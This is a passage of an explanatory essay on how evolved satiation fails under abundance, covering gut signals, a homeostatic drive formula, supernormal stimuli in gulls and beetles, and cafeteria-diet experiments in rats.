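# How evolved satiation fails under new abundance and supernormal stimuli

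## What satiation is and how it can depend on the environment

Satiation is the process by which an animal seeks or consumes less of a reward as it gets more of it, and eventually stops. A person leaves food on the plate, and a thirsty dog stops drinking while there is still water in the bowl. These limits evolved where food and other rewards were mostly scarce, dilute or hard to get. People have since changed those conditions for themselves and for the animals they keep, and experimenters have gone further by giving animals rewards that are stronger or easier to get than any in the wild. Satiation still works in some of these settings and fails in others. The evidence comes from studies of oversized dummy eggs, rich diets, electrical brain stimulation, drugs, money and, more recently, artificial agents designed to satiate.

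Eating is the natural place to start, since physiologists have traced in some detail how a meal ends.

### How a meal ends

Satiation works by negative feedback, in which a change triggers a response that opposes it. The review *Homeostatic medicine* lists four parts of such a loop: the controlled variable, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that checks the reading against a specified value, and an effector that acts on the difference. In a heated house, these are the air temperature, the thermometer, the thermostat and the boiler. In eating, the variable is the body's supply of energy and the effector is behaviour. Several sensors each respond to a cue, a detectable feature that normally accompanies the need but is not the need itself.

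Early in a meal, the stomach wall relaxes to make room for food, then tightens as the stomach fills. Nerve endings sensitive to that tension send signals along the vagus nerve to the brainstem. *The gut–brain axis in appetite, satiety, food intake, and eating behavior* (Clarke, Page and Eldeghaidy, 2024) reports that water-filled balloons of 400 to 800 millilitres in the stomach reduced how much people ate, and that larger balloons reduced it more. But *Vagally Mediated Gut-Brain Relationships in Appetite Control*, a 2021 review, cites work in which a 400-millilitre balloon, filling about 30% of the stomach, made no significant difference. Stretch probably contributes to fullness but does not determine meal size on its own. It also depends on the volume of food rather than its energy, so lettuce stretches the stomach as much as the same volume of nuts.

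Gut hormones respond to what the food contains. Fat and protein in the upper small intestine trigger the release of cholecystokinin (CCK), which acts within minutes. Blocking a CCK receptor made human volunteers eat more, feel hungrier and take longer to feel full, according to *Plant-Based Diets as a Therapeutic Strategy for Obesity*, a review from October 2026. Peptide YY (PYY) and glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1, the hormone that several weight-loss drugs mimic) come largely from cells further down the gut. They help end the meal and then prolong the fullness afterwards; PYY doesn't peak until an hour or two after eating. Physiologists therefore often use "satiation" for what ends a meal and "satiety" for what delays the next one.

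People often stop eating long before much of the meal has reached the lower gut (*Neurobiological and Microbiota Alterations After Bariatric Surgery*, 2025), so the decision to stop depends on a prediction of what the food will supply. Memory also contributes to this prediction. In *Do humans still forage in an obesogenic environment?*, Brunstrom and Cheon (2018) cite patients with severe amnesia who feel little satiety and will eat several meals in quick succession.

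Some satiation signals seem to matter only when meals are unusually large. When experimenters silenced or destroyed the brainstem neurons that produce GLP-1 in mice with free access to ordinary chow, neither food intake nor body weight changed. But when the experimenters provoked very large meals, by fasting the mice beforehand or offering a tasty liquid diet for a limited time, the mice without working GLP-1 neurons stopped eating later and so overate. *Reappraising the role of the vagus nerve in GLP‐1‐mediated regulation of eating* (2021) leaves open whether wild mice, which eat when they get the chance, would need these neurons every day. Either way, mice have evolved some capacity to cope with a glut of food.

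Over weeks and months, a different signal takes over. Fat tissue secretes the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to its own mass, so the amount in the blood tracks the body's fat stores. Many physiologists describe the result as a set point, a level that a regulating system acts to restore. But the system responds more strongly to falling leptin than to rising leptin. After weight loss, low leptin contributes to hunger and lower energy use, and replacing the missing hormone partly reverses these effects. According to *Effects of chronic leptin infusion on subsequent body weight and composition* (2014), giving extra leptin to rodents or people at or above their usual weight has little to no effect on how much they eat.

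LeDuc, Skowronski and Rosenbaum (2021), in *The Role of Leptin in the Development of Energy Homeostatic Systems*, treat the set point as a threshold below which hunger rises, and argue that it can move. In one experiment they describe, mice had raised leptin levels during their first three weeks of life. As adults on ordinary food, these mice were metabolically identical to their littermates, but on a high-fat diet they gained more weight, and the difference was significant within three days.

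Another limit on eating depends on flavour. Sensory-specific satiety is the decline in the pleasantness of a food as a person eats it, relative to foods the person has not eaten. Edmund Rolls came upon it while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control appetite. The neuron had responded to the sight of food and to a sweet taste, but stopped responding once the monkey was full. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021) recounts that when Rolls then offered the monkey a peanut, the neuron responded very strongly. According to *Sensory specific satiety* (Wilkinson and Brunstrom, 2016), the prevailing explanation is habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus.

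This limit depends on sameness, so variety weakens it. Rats ate more of a single diet when an experimenter served it with different odours, and *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* (2026) uses this result to explain the appeal of contrasting flavours. Researchers usually suggest that the mechanism evolved to promote a varied diet. *Savoring Satiety* (2025) reports that most studies have found it no weaker or stronger in people with obesity than in other people. A wide choice of foods can lead people to eat more even when the mechanism works normally.

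### The drive formula

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put the logic of "enough" into mathematics. They define drive as a measure of how far an internal quantity is from its set point. For a single need, one version of their formula is

D = (set point − level)²

The reward from a portion of food is the fall in drive that it brings about:

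reward = D before − D after

Reward defined in this way is called homeostatic reward. It depends on the eater's state as well as on the food, which matches everyday experience and some simple experiments. The physiologist Michel Cabanac had fasting volunteers smell orange syrup repeatedly for an hour, and they kept rating it as pleasant. When the same volunteers drank 100 grams of glucose in water, their ratings fell steeply (*On the state-dependent nature of odor perception*, 2022).

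Suppose the set point is 10, the eater's level is 4, and food comes in portions of 3. Drive starts at 36. The first portion raises the level to 7 and cuts drive to 9, a reward of 27. The second raises the level to 10 and cuts drive to zero, a reward of 9. A third would raise the level to 13 and drive back to 9, a reward of −9. An eater who accepts only portions with a positive reward stops after two portions, or 6 units.

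If the sensor registers only a third of each portion, the eater applies the same rule to this faulty reading.

| Portion | True level afterwards | Reward if the sensor is accurate | Reward if it registers a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | −9 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 5 |
| 5 | 19 | – | 3 |
| 6 | 22 | – | 1 |
| 7 | 25 | – | −1 |

The eater now takes six portions, or 18 units instead of 6. Its true level is 22, and its true drive would be 144, four times what it was at the start. Yet the set point and the rule are unchanged, and the rewards add up to 36 in both cases (a cap that becomes important with artificial agents). The eater still becomes satiated, but at a level above its set point.

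This example is harsher than Keramati and Gutkin's own model, in which the eater may misjudge a portion but its internal level still follows what it has swallowed. A simulated drinker that gets half its water untasted, through a stomach tube, fills up more slowly but stops at the same total. In experiments, the total amount of water also determined when thirsty animals stopped, whatever the route. An animal can therefore misjudge each mouthful and still stop at the right amount if some later sensor measures the total correctly, but satiation goes wrong when the reading of the level itself is off.

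Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward, and prefers sooner rewards to later ones, also keeps its deviations from the set point as small as possible. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates of what food will do are right on average. To model very tasty food, they modify the rule by adding a bonus that does not depend on drive. In the example above, a bonus of 10 per portion would turn the third portion's −9 into +1, but the fourth would still be −17, so the eater would stop at 13 instead of 10. Their simulated eaters also settle above the set point and stay there, so with a fixed bonus the eater eats more before stopping but still stops.

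The formula models behaviour, and nobody has observed it directly in the brain. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), which applies the theory to salt appetite, lists observing the drive function as an open challenge.

### Evolutionary mismatch

In the example, the same rule gave a good or bad result depending on how the food related to the sensor. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch, which means that a trait works badly because the environment differs from the one in which it was selected. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines a trait by its function, which depends on the trait's history. The effect that caused the trait to spread is its "selected effect", and mismatch is any change in the environment that prevents the trait from producing that effect or makes it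 worse at doing so. For example, pale peppered moths were well hidden on lichen-covered bark. When factory smoke killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark, the moths' colouring developed just as before but no longer hid them.

Mismatch need not be harmful under this definition. A mouse is better off in a place without cats, even though its skill at escaping them has no use there. Other philosophers have built harm into the definition, but Cofnas's neutral version is more useful here because it separates the question of whether a limit has stopped doing what it evolved to do from the question of whether anyone is worse off.

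Satiation is especially prone to mismatch because drives tend to match how often their objects were available in the past. Cofnas retells the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's observation of a cat shut in a room with a steady supply of live mice. At first the cat stalks, catches, kills and eats them. After several mice it kills without eating, then it catches mice and lets them go, and finally it only stalks. Each step has its own satiation point, and the drive to perform the early steps lasts longest because cats evolved where most hunts failed partway, whereas the mice in the room can't escape.

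Evolution did not provide for such situations in advance because selection works through differences in survival and reproduction, and a difference in behaviour that never shows affects neither. Suppose two animals eat identically when 6 units of food or fewer are available, but when offered 60, one stops at 10 and the other eats until it is ill. If no ancestor ever found more than 6 units, this difference never affected how many offspring were left, so selection could not favour the animal that stops. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, make the same point about flexible traits in general: in environments that a population has rarely met, the response can take any shape. That response may still happen to be a good one, so the argument doesn't imply that satiation will fail in every new setting, only that we can't count on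 it to work.

One objection to putting this too strongly is that general intelligence may have evolved specifically to deal with novelty, as some psychologists hold. Critics reply that this idea is incoherent because adaptations can evolve only in response to features that recur. Cofnas takes no side on whether intelligence did evolve this way, but argues that the idea is coherent because novelty itself recurs in an environment that keeps changing. A species in such an environment might evolve a general ability to learn and plan. Its members could use that ability in situations none of their ancestors had met, which would give them a defence separate from satiation.

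Two mathematical models by the same three biologists differ in how they treat surpluses that were rare but not unknown. *Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) simulates an animal that must forage to avoid starving but risks meeting predators while foraging. Storing too little fat lowers its survival steeply, while storing too much lowers it only gently. Selection for an upper limit is therefore weak, and the paper suggests that very rewarding tastes could easily overcome it. In *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality* (McNamara, Houston and Higginson, 2015), the upper limit works as it should but is high. An animal that meets a short glut does best to fatten well past its normal level and then rest in safety until the fat is gone. If the glut never ends, the animal stays that fat, which harms it.

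The models predict the same outcome but differ on whether satiation is weak or merely adapted to brief periods of abundance. McNamara and colleagues also acknowledge that, because hunter-gatherers do not typically become obese, it is hard to see how selection could have tuned behaviour at weights that people could not reach.

### Four ways a limit can fail

Cofnas divides evolutionary mismatches into traits that fail to develop, traits that develop but have no effect, misreadings of the environment, and wrong responses to it. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, distinguish cues that have changed in intensity, cues that something else has replaced, and normal responses that now misfire. Both schemes cover every kind of mismatch, from myopia to birds flying into windows. For satiation, the narrower question of what happened to the limit matters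 more, so the following sections sort each case into the four categories below. These categories come from neither scheme, and a case can fall into more than one.

**There was no inner limit.** Scarcity or effort limited consumption instead. Brunstrom and Cheon note that foragers spend long periods searching for food, and that an ancestral hunter-gatherer would probably have found it difficult to eat enough to become obese. An animal that stops because the next portion is too much trouble to get behaves just like one that has had enough, and an observer can distinguish them only by removing the trouble.

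**The limit responds to a cue that no longer tracks the need.** The eater whose sensor registers only a third of each portion is an example. The mechanism is sound and would work again if the cue tracked the need as it once did. Supernormal stimuli also act through this reliance on cues, because they exaggerate a natural cue and draw a stronger response than the real thing.

**The reward bypasses the sensor.** In the drive formula, a portion is rewarding because it moves the level, and that movement eventually makes further portions unrewarding. If something instead delivers a bonus of 10 each time without moving the level, the hundredth dose is as rewarding as the first. Only something outside the formula, such as exhaustion, injury or a competing need, can then end the sequence.

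**Exposure moves the limit.** Here the sensor is accurate and the feedback works, but a history of abundance has shifted the set point. If the set point rises from 10 to 16, an eater that starts at 4 takes four portions instead of two. At level 10, where it used to stop, its drive is now 36, the same as it originally was at level 4. Removing the abundance does not undo this failure, at least not immediately, because the eater now defends the higher level.

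## Gulls, beetles and oversized eggs: supernormal stimuli in animals

The idea of a supernormal stimulus comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed animals crude models of other animals and objects, changing one feature at a time to find out which ones mattered. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) concluded that innate responses depend on only a few features, which he called sign stimuli. A robin defending its territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Gulls tried to incubate all sorts of objects, as long as they were rounded.

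Relying on so few features usually does no harm, because in the wild they rarely occur without the real thing. A supernormal stimulus exaggerates one or more of those features.

### The red rod

Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck described showing newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which hardly resembled a head.

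Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) did so with a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Her 31 chicks were about a day old on average, had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. They averaged 21.7 pecks at the rod in 30 seconds, about 27% more than the 17.1 at a model of an adult's head.

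The rod was a painted knitting needle and the head was flat card, so the rod's roundness might account for some of this. In a second experiment, with 22 other chicks, Ross-Smith added the rod's features to the card head one at a time. The results make it less likely that roundness is the full explanation.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
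| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The stripes had the largest effect, although no gull has white stripes like these on its bill. The four separate increases add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5. Tinbergen had described the same pattern in other species. He called it heterogeneous summation, meaning that different sign stimuli add together and a gain in one can make up for a lack of another.

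In a third experiment, the rod's advantage almost disappeared. Chicks pecked at it 22.0 times and at the ordinary head 20.1 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ross-Smith suggests that pecking approaches a maximum once a model has enough of the attractive features. That could explain why several of the altered heads drew as many pecks as the rod, but not why the ordinary head drew twice as many as before. The effect seems to be real, but its size varies a great deal between tests.

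Chicks also did not prefer the extreme of every feature. When Ross-Smith offered them rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick, they pecked most at those of 3 and 4.5 millimetres.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and its spot looks long. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of a head seen from below, and it drew no more pecks than the side view. She found more support for the idea that the rod resembles food. Parents on Flat Holm feed young chicks reddish, segmented ragworms. In an earlier study of another gull species, chicks called to models of heads but were fairly quiet while pecking at rods. She could not rule out that the response to the rod is a simple by-product of how the chicks' nervous system works. But if the food explanation is right, the chicks were treating the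 rod as a worm rather than as an exaggerated version of their parent's bill.

### Tinbergen's beak-colour data

Tinbergen also tested the colour of the spot on the gull's bill. The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had shown chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural red spot and one with the spot painted yellow to match the bill. Two chicks taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red spot and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen pointed out that nobody had tried other colours. When he tried them on cardboard heads, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one.

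Tinbergen later blamed his method. He had shown the red-spotted model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to allow for this. In later accounts he omitted the correction and described an experiment he had never run, in which he showed every model equally often.

The original data sheets stayed at Leiden University when Tinbergen left for Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, writes that he noticed the discrepancies and his students suggested repeating the work. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the models. Red was the favourite when they showed all the models equally often, but not when they showed the red-spotted model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had really done. The other colours kept the same ranking in both versions.

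So Tinbergen was right about the colour, although he reported an experiment he had not done. The rod result involves different models, and Ross-Smith's results with chicks independently support it.

The replication is also relevant to satiation. Chicks in the first version lost more interest in the red-spotted model than in the others because they saw it so often, even though red was the most attractive colour. This looks like habituation, which also seems to be why a single food becomes less appealing during a meal.

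### Oversized eggs

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied how gulls recognise their eggs. In the 1950s and 1960s he made about 200 dummy eggs, some patterned, some square and some gigantic, and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that the gulls paid little attention to spots or colour, ignored a flat egg beside the nest and had little interest in square ones. It says a gull would do anything in its power to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. The account is qualitative, so it supports a preference for big, rounded eggs but doesn't measure how strong that preference was.

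Other birds have similar biases. Ross-Smith lists experiments in which oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers responded most to eggs of unusual size or colour.

### Why preferences overshoot

Gulls prefer eggs too large for any gull to have laid. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, explained such preferences by an asymmetry in past selection. If mistakes on one side of the normal range were harmful, selection pushed the preference toward the other side, and if extremes on that other side never occurred, there was no selection against preferring them.

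Suppose that real eggs are 6 to 8 centimetres long, and that smaller objects are mostly pebbles or eggs that won't hatch. One gull's preference rises with size up to 8 centimetres and then falls, while another's keeps rising. The two gulls behave identically and raise equally many chicks until an experimenter brings a 12-centimetre egg. As with the stopping rules discussed earlier, the difference between their preferences never shows under ordinary conditions.

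On its own, the argument explains why an overshoot can persist, but not why overshoots are so common in animals. Selection also doesn't act against a gull whose preference weakens as eggs become oversized. One reason may be that nervous systems have biases that show only when the right stimulus appears. For example, female least auklets, a kind of seabird, prefer males with crests, although males of their own species have none. Another is that a preference may have evolved for a different purpose. Several fish species are drawn to red mates whether or not their own males are red, perhaps because red also marks nutritious food.

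*Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) calls a preference open-ended when the response does not decline within the range considered. Whether a preference counts as open-ended therefore also depends on the range the experimenter tested.

Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, measured such preferences in a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika. The fish live in empty snail shells, where they hide from predators and raise their young. In natural shells, length, width and the size of the opening all increase together, so researchers can't tell from the fish's choices which of these matters. The team therefore scanned a shell and 3D-printed copies that differed in only one respect. They split 80 fish into four groups and varied a different feature for each: overall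 size, length, width of the opening or intactness. Each fish had 20 hours to pick one of seven copies, and nearly all did this four times.

The copies varied in overall size, length and opening width, each from three standard deviations below the natural average to three above. The fish's favourite overall size averaged 2.6 standard deviations above the natural mean, and their favourite length averaged 2.1 above. Their favourite opening width averaged 1.4 above, but this preference was no stronger than random choice would produce. The fish also strongly preferred intact shells to broken ones.

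These copies were extreme but still natural. A shell three standard deviations longer than average measures about 61 millimetres, and the longest of 113 shells from the lake measured 60. Bose and colleagues note that testing for a supernormal response would require larger copies. A preference for very large shells would rarely have its full effect in the wild, because such shells are scarce. Nearly all natural shells coil to the right, and when the researchers offered right-coiled and left-coiled copies, the fish took the right-coiled one in 28 of 34 choices, so they weren't simply drawn to whatever was unusual.

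Learning can also produce an overshoot, which psychologists call peak shift. Suppose an animal gets food when it responds to a 6-centimetre line but not when it responds to a 5-centimetre one. It learns to approach the first and avoid the second, and both tendencies spread to similar lengths. In this made-up example, attraction is 10 at 6 centimetres, 8 one centimetre away, 4 two away and 1 three away. Aversion is 8 at 5 centimetres, 6 one centimetre away, 2 two away and zero beyond that. If the animal's response is attraction minus aversion, it is 4 at 6 centimetres and peaks at 6 at 7 centimetres, a length that never earned food.

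| Line length (cm) | Attraction | Aversion | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The animal responds most to a line of 7 centimetres, which it has never seen. The aversion still suppresses the response at 6 centimetres but has mostly gone by 7. The response soon falls again at greater lengths, so the overshoot is limited. Under Staddon's argument, by contrast, a preference could rise indefinitely.

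Peak shift can't readily explain the red rod, because chicks fresh from an incubator had no such training. But Ross-Smith notes that some researchers regard innate and learned overshoots as essentially the same thing, involving different amounts of learning.

### Choosing badly and failing to stop

Most of these experiments show animals choosing the wrong object, or responding too strongly to it during a short test, which is different from failing to stop. A gull that rolls a giant egg into its nest may be content with one. The cichlids picked very large shells, but each fish settled on a single shell at a time. Ross-Smith's figures are for 30 seconds of pecking, which is too short to show when a chick would have stopped.

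To test satiation, an experimenter would have to leave an animal with the exaggerated object and with the natural one, and compare how long it kept responding to each. The gull studies offer only hints. Ten Cate and colleagues found waning interest, and Ross-Smith's chicks pecked less at the third model they saw than at the first, whatever the order of the models. She thinks they were getting used to the test surroundings rather than to the models. Since pecking at a model never brings food, fullness did not cause either decline.

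Tinbergen's idea of summation suggests how a strong stimulus might still affect when an animal stops. He thought an animal responds once its internal motivation and the external stimuli add up to a threshold. His everyday example was appetite, which can increase with the sight of food, lively company or an attractive table.

Suppose an animal acts whenever its motivation plus the value of the stimulus reaches a threshold of 10, and that its motivation starts at 8 and falls by 1 with each act. A natural stimulus worth 5 then produces four acts, at motivation levels of 8, 7, 6 and 5. An exaggerated stimulus worth 8 produces seven, so the animal still becomes satiated, but later. A stimulus worth 10 or more reaches the threshold even with no motivation, so the animal continues until something else stops it.

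This differs from the drive formula, in which a fixed bonus delays stopping but cannot prevent it, because the penalty for overshooting keeps growing. In Tinbergen's scheme, motivation can run out, but continuing after that carries no penalty. A limit that makes more of a reward unpleasant therefore protects better against a strong stimulus than one that only removes the desire for more. The gull experiments do not show which kind of limit governs begging or incubation.

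Different stages of the same behaviour can also depend on different cues. Tinbergen found that herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well but pecked at red objects and threw them out of the nest. When he gave a gull a bright red egg of normal size and shape, the bird repeatedly began to sit, then stopped to peck at it. If it managed to sit, it settled, because it was now responding to the egg's feel instead of its colour. An imitation may therefore provide the cue that starts a behaviour but lack the one needed to complete it.

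An Australian jewel beetle may have run into this problem. The males fly in search of females, which are larger and cannot fly. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males in Dongara, Western Australia, trying to mate with "stubbies", 375-millilitre beer bottles, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. The bottles resemble a female in colour and contours. Beer was not the attraction, since the bottles were long dry and the beetles did not gather at the open end.

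Gwynne and Rentz placed four bottles on open ground. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes. In total, six males mounted the bottles, and none left unless the researchers removed it. Elsewhere, one male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

This comes closer to a failure to stop than anything in the gull experiments. Normal mating presumably ends with some event that a bottle cannot provide. If so, the male never gets the signal to stop, and the case belongs with limits that respond to a cue that no longer tracks the need. However, the test offered the males only bottles, so it did not measure whether they preferred a bottle to a female. It also does not show how long they would have stayed, or how that compares with an ordinary mating.

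### Evolutionary traps

Conservation biologists would call the bottles an evolutionary trap, in which something new resembles a cue that used to lead to a good outcome, so an animal's normal response now harms it. This is a form of evolutionary mismatch, and the new object does not have to be more attractive than the old one. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* (Greggor, Clayton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of plastic waste, which fish, turtles and seabirds swallow because its colour, shape and movement often resemble those of prey. Two of the four bottles had attracted male beetles within half an hour, which is a small measure of how readily a trap can work, but not of how many matings the population lost.

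The simplest remedy is to change the object that attracts the animals. Greggor and colleagues suggest that bottles in other colours and textures would no longer attract the beetles, and report that simple alterations to lighthouses and oil rigs can stop their lights from attracting birds.

Animals can also escape a trap through evolution, without such help. People brought the poisonous cane toad to Australia, where many native predators mistake it for prey. Red-bellied black snakes have persisted in some places because snakes with smaller jaws, which can't swallow a toad large enough to kill them, survived. This change limited how much poison the snakes could take in but left their attraction to toads in place.

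The common planigale, a small marsupial, learns to avoid toads if it survives a small dose of their poison. Crimson-spotted rainbowfish do the same, and comparisons between populations with and without toads suggest that selection has favoured fish that learn this aversion. Both species have still suffered losses, though less severe than those of toad-eating snakes.

An animal can learn from a mistake only if it survives it. The northern quoll, a larger marsupial predator, attacks big toads boldly and often dies in the first encounter, even though it is able to learn to avoid them. Researchers therefore fed quolls small dead toads coated with a chemical that causes nausea. After their release, the trained quolls avoided live toads and survived.

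The lesson took hold partly because animals associate nausea with a taste more easily than with a light or a shock, and partly because the sickness came soon after the meal. By contrast, rich food, which some researchers regard as a supernormal stimulus for people, tastes good and provides real energy, and any harm may take years to appear.

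## Rats offered unlimited rich food

Unlike the gull and beetle experiments, studies of rats offered rich food have left animals with an exaggerated stimulus for long enough to show when they would stop eating. A laboratory rat normally lives on chow, a plain, balanced pellet, and an adult with unlimited chow keeps a fairly steady weight. The experimenters add richer food, leave both in the cage for weeks or months, and record what the rat eats and how much it weighs.

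### The cafeteria diet

Sclafani and Springer (1976), in *Dietary obesity in adult rats*, offered rats supermarket foods such as salami and cookies alongside their chow, and the rats became obese. The researchers did not record how much the rats ate because the diet was too complex. Others soon adopted the method, now known as the cafeteria diet. The review *Preclinical models for obesity research* describes how Rothwell, Stock and colleagues gave rats four human foods a day from a selection of more than 40. Rats of four strains took in more energy and gained fat within 15 days. According to the review, the method's main weakness is that the diet is hard to standardise.

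In 2010 Paul Johnson and Paul Kenny of the Scripps Research Institute in Florida reported a similar experiment with closer measurements. All 31 rats, males weighing 300 to 350 grams, had unlimited chow for 40 days. Nine had only chow, 11 could also eat rich food for an hour a day, and 11 could eat it for 18 to 23 hours a day. The rich food included bacon, sausage, cheesecake, frosting and chocolate.

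The rats with extended access ate almost twice as many calories as the other two groups and gained almost twice as much weight. Only about 5% of their calories came from chow. The other groups gained a normal 80 to 100 grams. The rats with one hour of access a day binged, eating about two-thirds of their daily calories in that hour, but they ate so much less chow the rest of the time that their daily total matched that of the chow-only group.

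The gap can grow much larger with time. In *Altered Feeding Patterns in Rats Exposed to a Palatable Cafeteria Diet*, rats on the cafeteria diet for 16 weeks increased their weight by about 270%, compared with 170% for rats on chow. The cafeteria-fed rats took in twice as much energy and, if both groups started at the same weight, ended about 37% heavier.

Part of the reason is that rich food has more energy per gram, so a rat that stops eating at a given volume takes in more energy. In a similar experiment, *Rats Eat a Cafeteria-Style Diet to Excess but Eat Smaller Amounts*, the cafeteria diet supplied 15.3 kilojoules per gram, 39% more than the 11 in chow. That difference is too small to explain a doubling of energy intake, so the rats probably ate a greater weight of food as well. Variety may have contributed, since sensory-specific satiety applies to one food at a time. The diet may also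 impair this form of satiety directly. *Cafeteria diet impairs expression of sensory-specific satiety and stimulus-outcome learning* found that it was weaker in rats that had lived on such foods.

Weight gain alone does not prove that satiation failed, however. In one 60-week experiment, rats on a diet with 42% of its calories from fat ate almost exactly as many calories as rats on chow, about 36,100 each. The rats on the high-fat diet still ended with 51% body fat, compared with 30% in the chow group. Whatever limited their calorie intake was working as usual.

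### Whether satiation vanished or moved

If unlimited rich food abolished satiation, a rat's weight should climb until illness or some physical limit stopped it, but if the food only made the rat eat more before feeling full, its weight should level off at a higher value.

Most of the evidence suggests that rich food raises the level at which rats regulate their weight. *What makes food fattening?* (2005) cites a 1964 experiment in which rats with tastier food settled at a higher weight, and describes Sclafani and Springer's rats as regulating their weight at a higher level. Johnson and Kenny's rats tended to eat less of the cafeteria food as the 40 days went on. In the 16-week experiment, however, the rats on the rich diet kept gaining faster than those on chow. The chow group also more than doubled in weight, so the rats were still growing, and the experiment may have ended before any plateau.

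Rats that had overeaten cafeteria food ate less chow than usual, and ate it less often, when experimenters offered them only chow. Johnson and Kenny's extended-access rats also ate much less once the rich food was gone. An animal with no working satiation would have overeaten chow too. The rats may have eaten less because their large fat stores suppressed hunger, or because chow was less appealing after cheesecake, and the drop in intake doesn't show which explanation is right.

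Experiments differ on whether rats then lose the extra weight. Johnson and Kenny's rats lost weight gradually over the two weeks they were followed. In *Diet-induced adipocyte number increase in adult rats* (1978), Faust, Johnson and colleagues kept rats on a very tasty diet for several months, and these rats also lost weight on chow. Their fat cells shrank to normal size, but the additional cells they had grown remained.

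Rolls, Rowe and Turner (1980) found the clearest case of a lasting change, in *Persistent obesity in rats following a period of consumption*. Adult male rats ate rich, mixed foods for 90 days. When only chow was left, they ate less at first but soon ate as much as the control group, and they stayed heavier. A raised set point would explain this. Guo, Jou and colleagues (2009) found a similar effect in mice, in *Persistent Diet-Induced Obesity in Male C57BL/6 Mice Resulting from Temporary Obesigenic Diets*. They gave mice a high-fat diet for seven weeks, with or without a sweet liquid supplement. The mice reached 44.6 grams with the supplement and 39.8 grams without it, compared with 28.6 grams on chow, and some of the obesity persisted after the diet ended.

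The length of the diet does not explain these differences, because Faust's rats had months of rich food and still lost weight afterward. The rats may have undergone two different kinds of shift. In the drive formula, a fixed bonus for tasty food makes an eater settle above its set point only while the food is available, whereas a raised set point persists after the food is gone. Faust's rats look more like the first case and Rolls's like the second, though the lasting increase in fat cells suggests that Faust's rats did not fully return to their earlier state.

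### Sham feeding

A rat on a cafeteria diet still ends each meal. To find out what makes a rat stop eating, physiologists use sham feeding, in which the rat tastes and swallows liquid food that then drains out of its stomach through a surgically fitted tube. The stomach therefore doesn't fill, and little or no food reaches the intestines.

In their first sham meal, rats drink about as much as they would if the food stayed in the stomach, and they drink more only over further tests, according to *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet*. The rats have probably learned how filling a given taste normally is, and stop drinking based on that prediction. The prediction fades after enough meals that never fill them. Signals from the stomach and gut therefore help to end the current meal and also keep the rat's expectations accurate for later ones.

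The effect is more extreme with thirst. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* reports that animals drink far more water than they need when it drains out of their stomachs, and that many continue until they seem tired. Running water into the intestine at the same time reduces this drinking, especially in larger amounts, but doesn't stop it completely.

Sham feeding removes signals from both the stomach and the intestine, so it can't show what each contributes. Researchers have separated them by closing the stomach's exit with an inflatable cuff. With the exit closed, salt water in a rat's stomach reduced eating about as much as a nutrient solution did (described in *Review on the Regional Effects of Gastrointestinal Luminal Stimulation on Appetite*). This confirms that the stomach's signal depends on volume.

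Rats on a cafeteria diet retain their food, so both kinds of signal still operate, unlike in sham feeding, where the reward bypasses the sensor.

### Reward thresholds and a warning light

Johnson and Kenny also tested how rich food affects the brain's response to reward. Before the diet began, they implanted an electrode in each rat's hypothalamus and trained the rat to turn a wheel for pulses of current. A rat's reward threshold is the weakest current it will still work for. A rise in this threshold suggests that the reward system has become less responsive.

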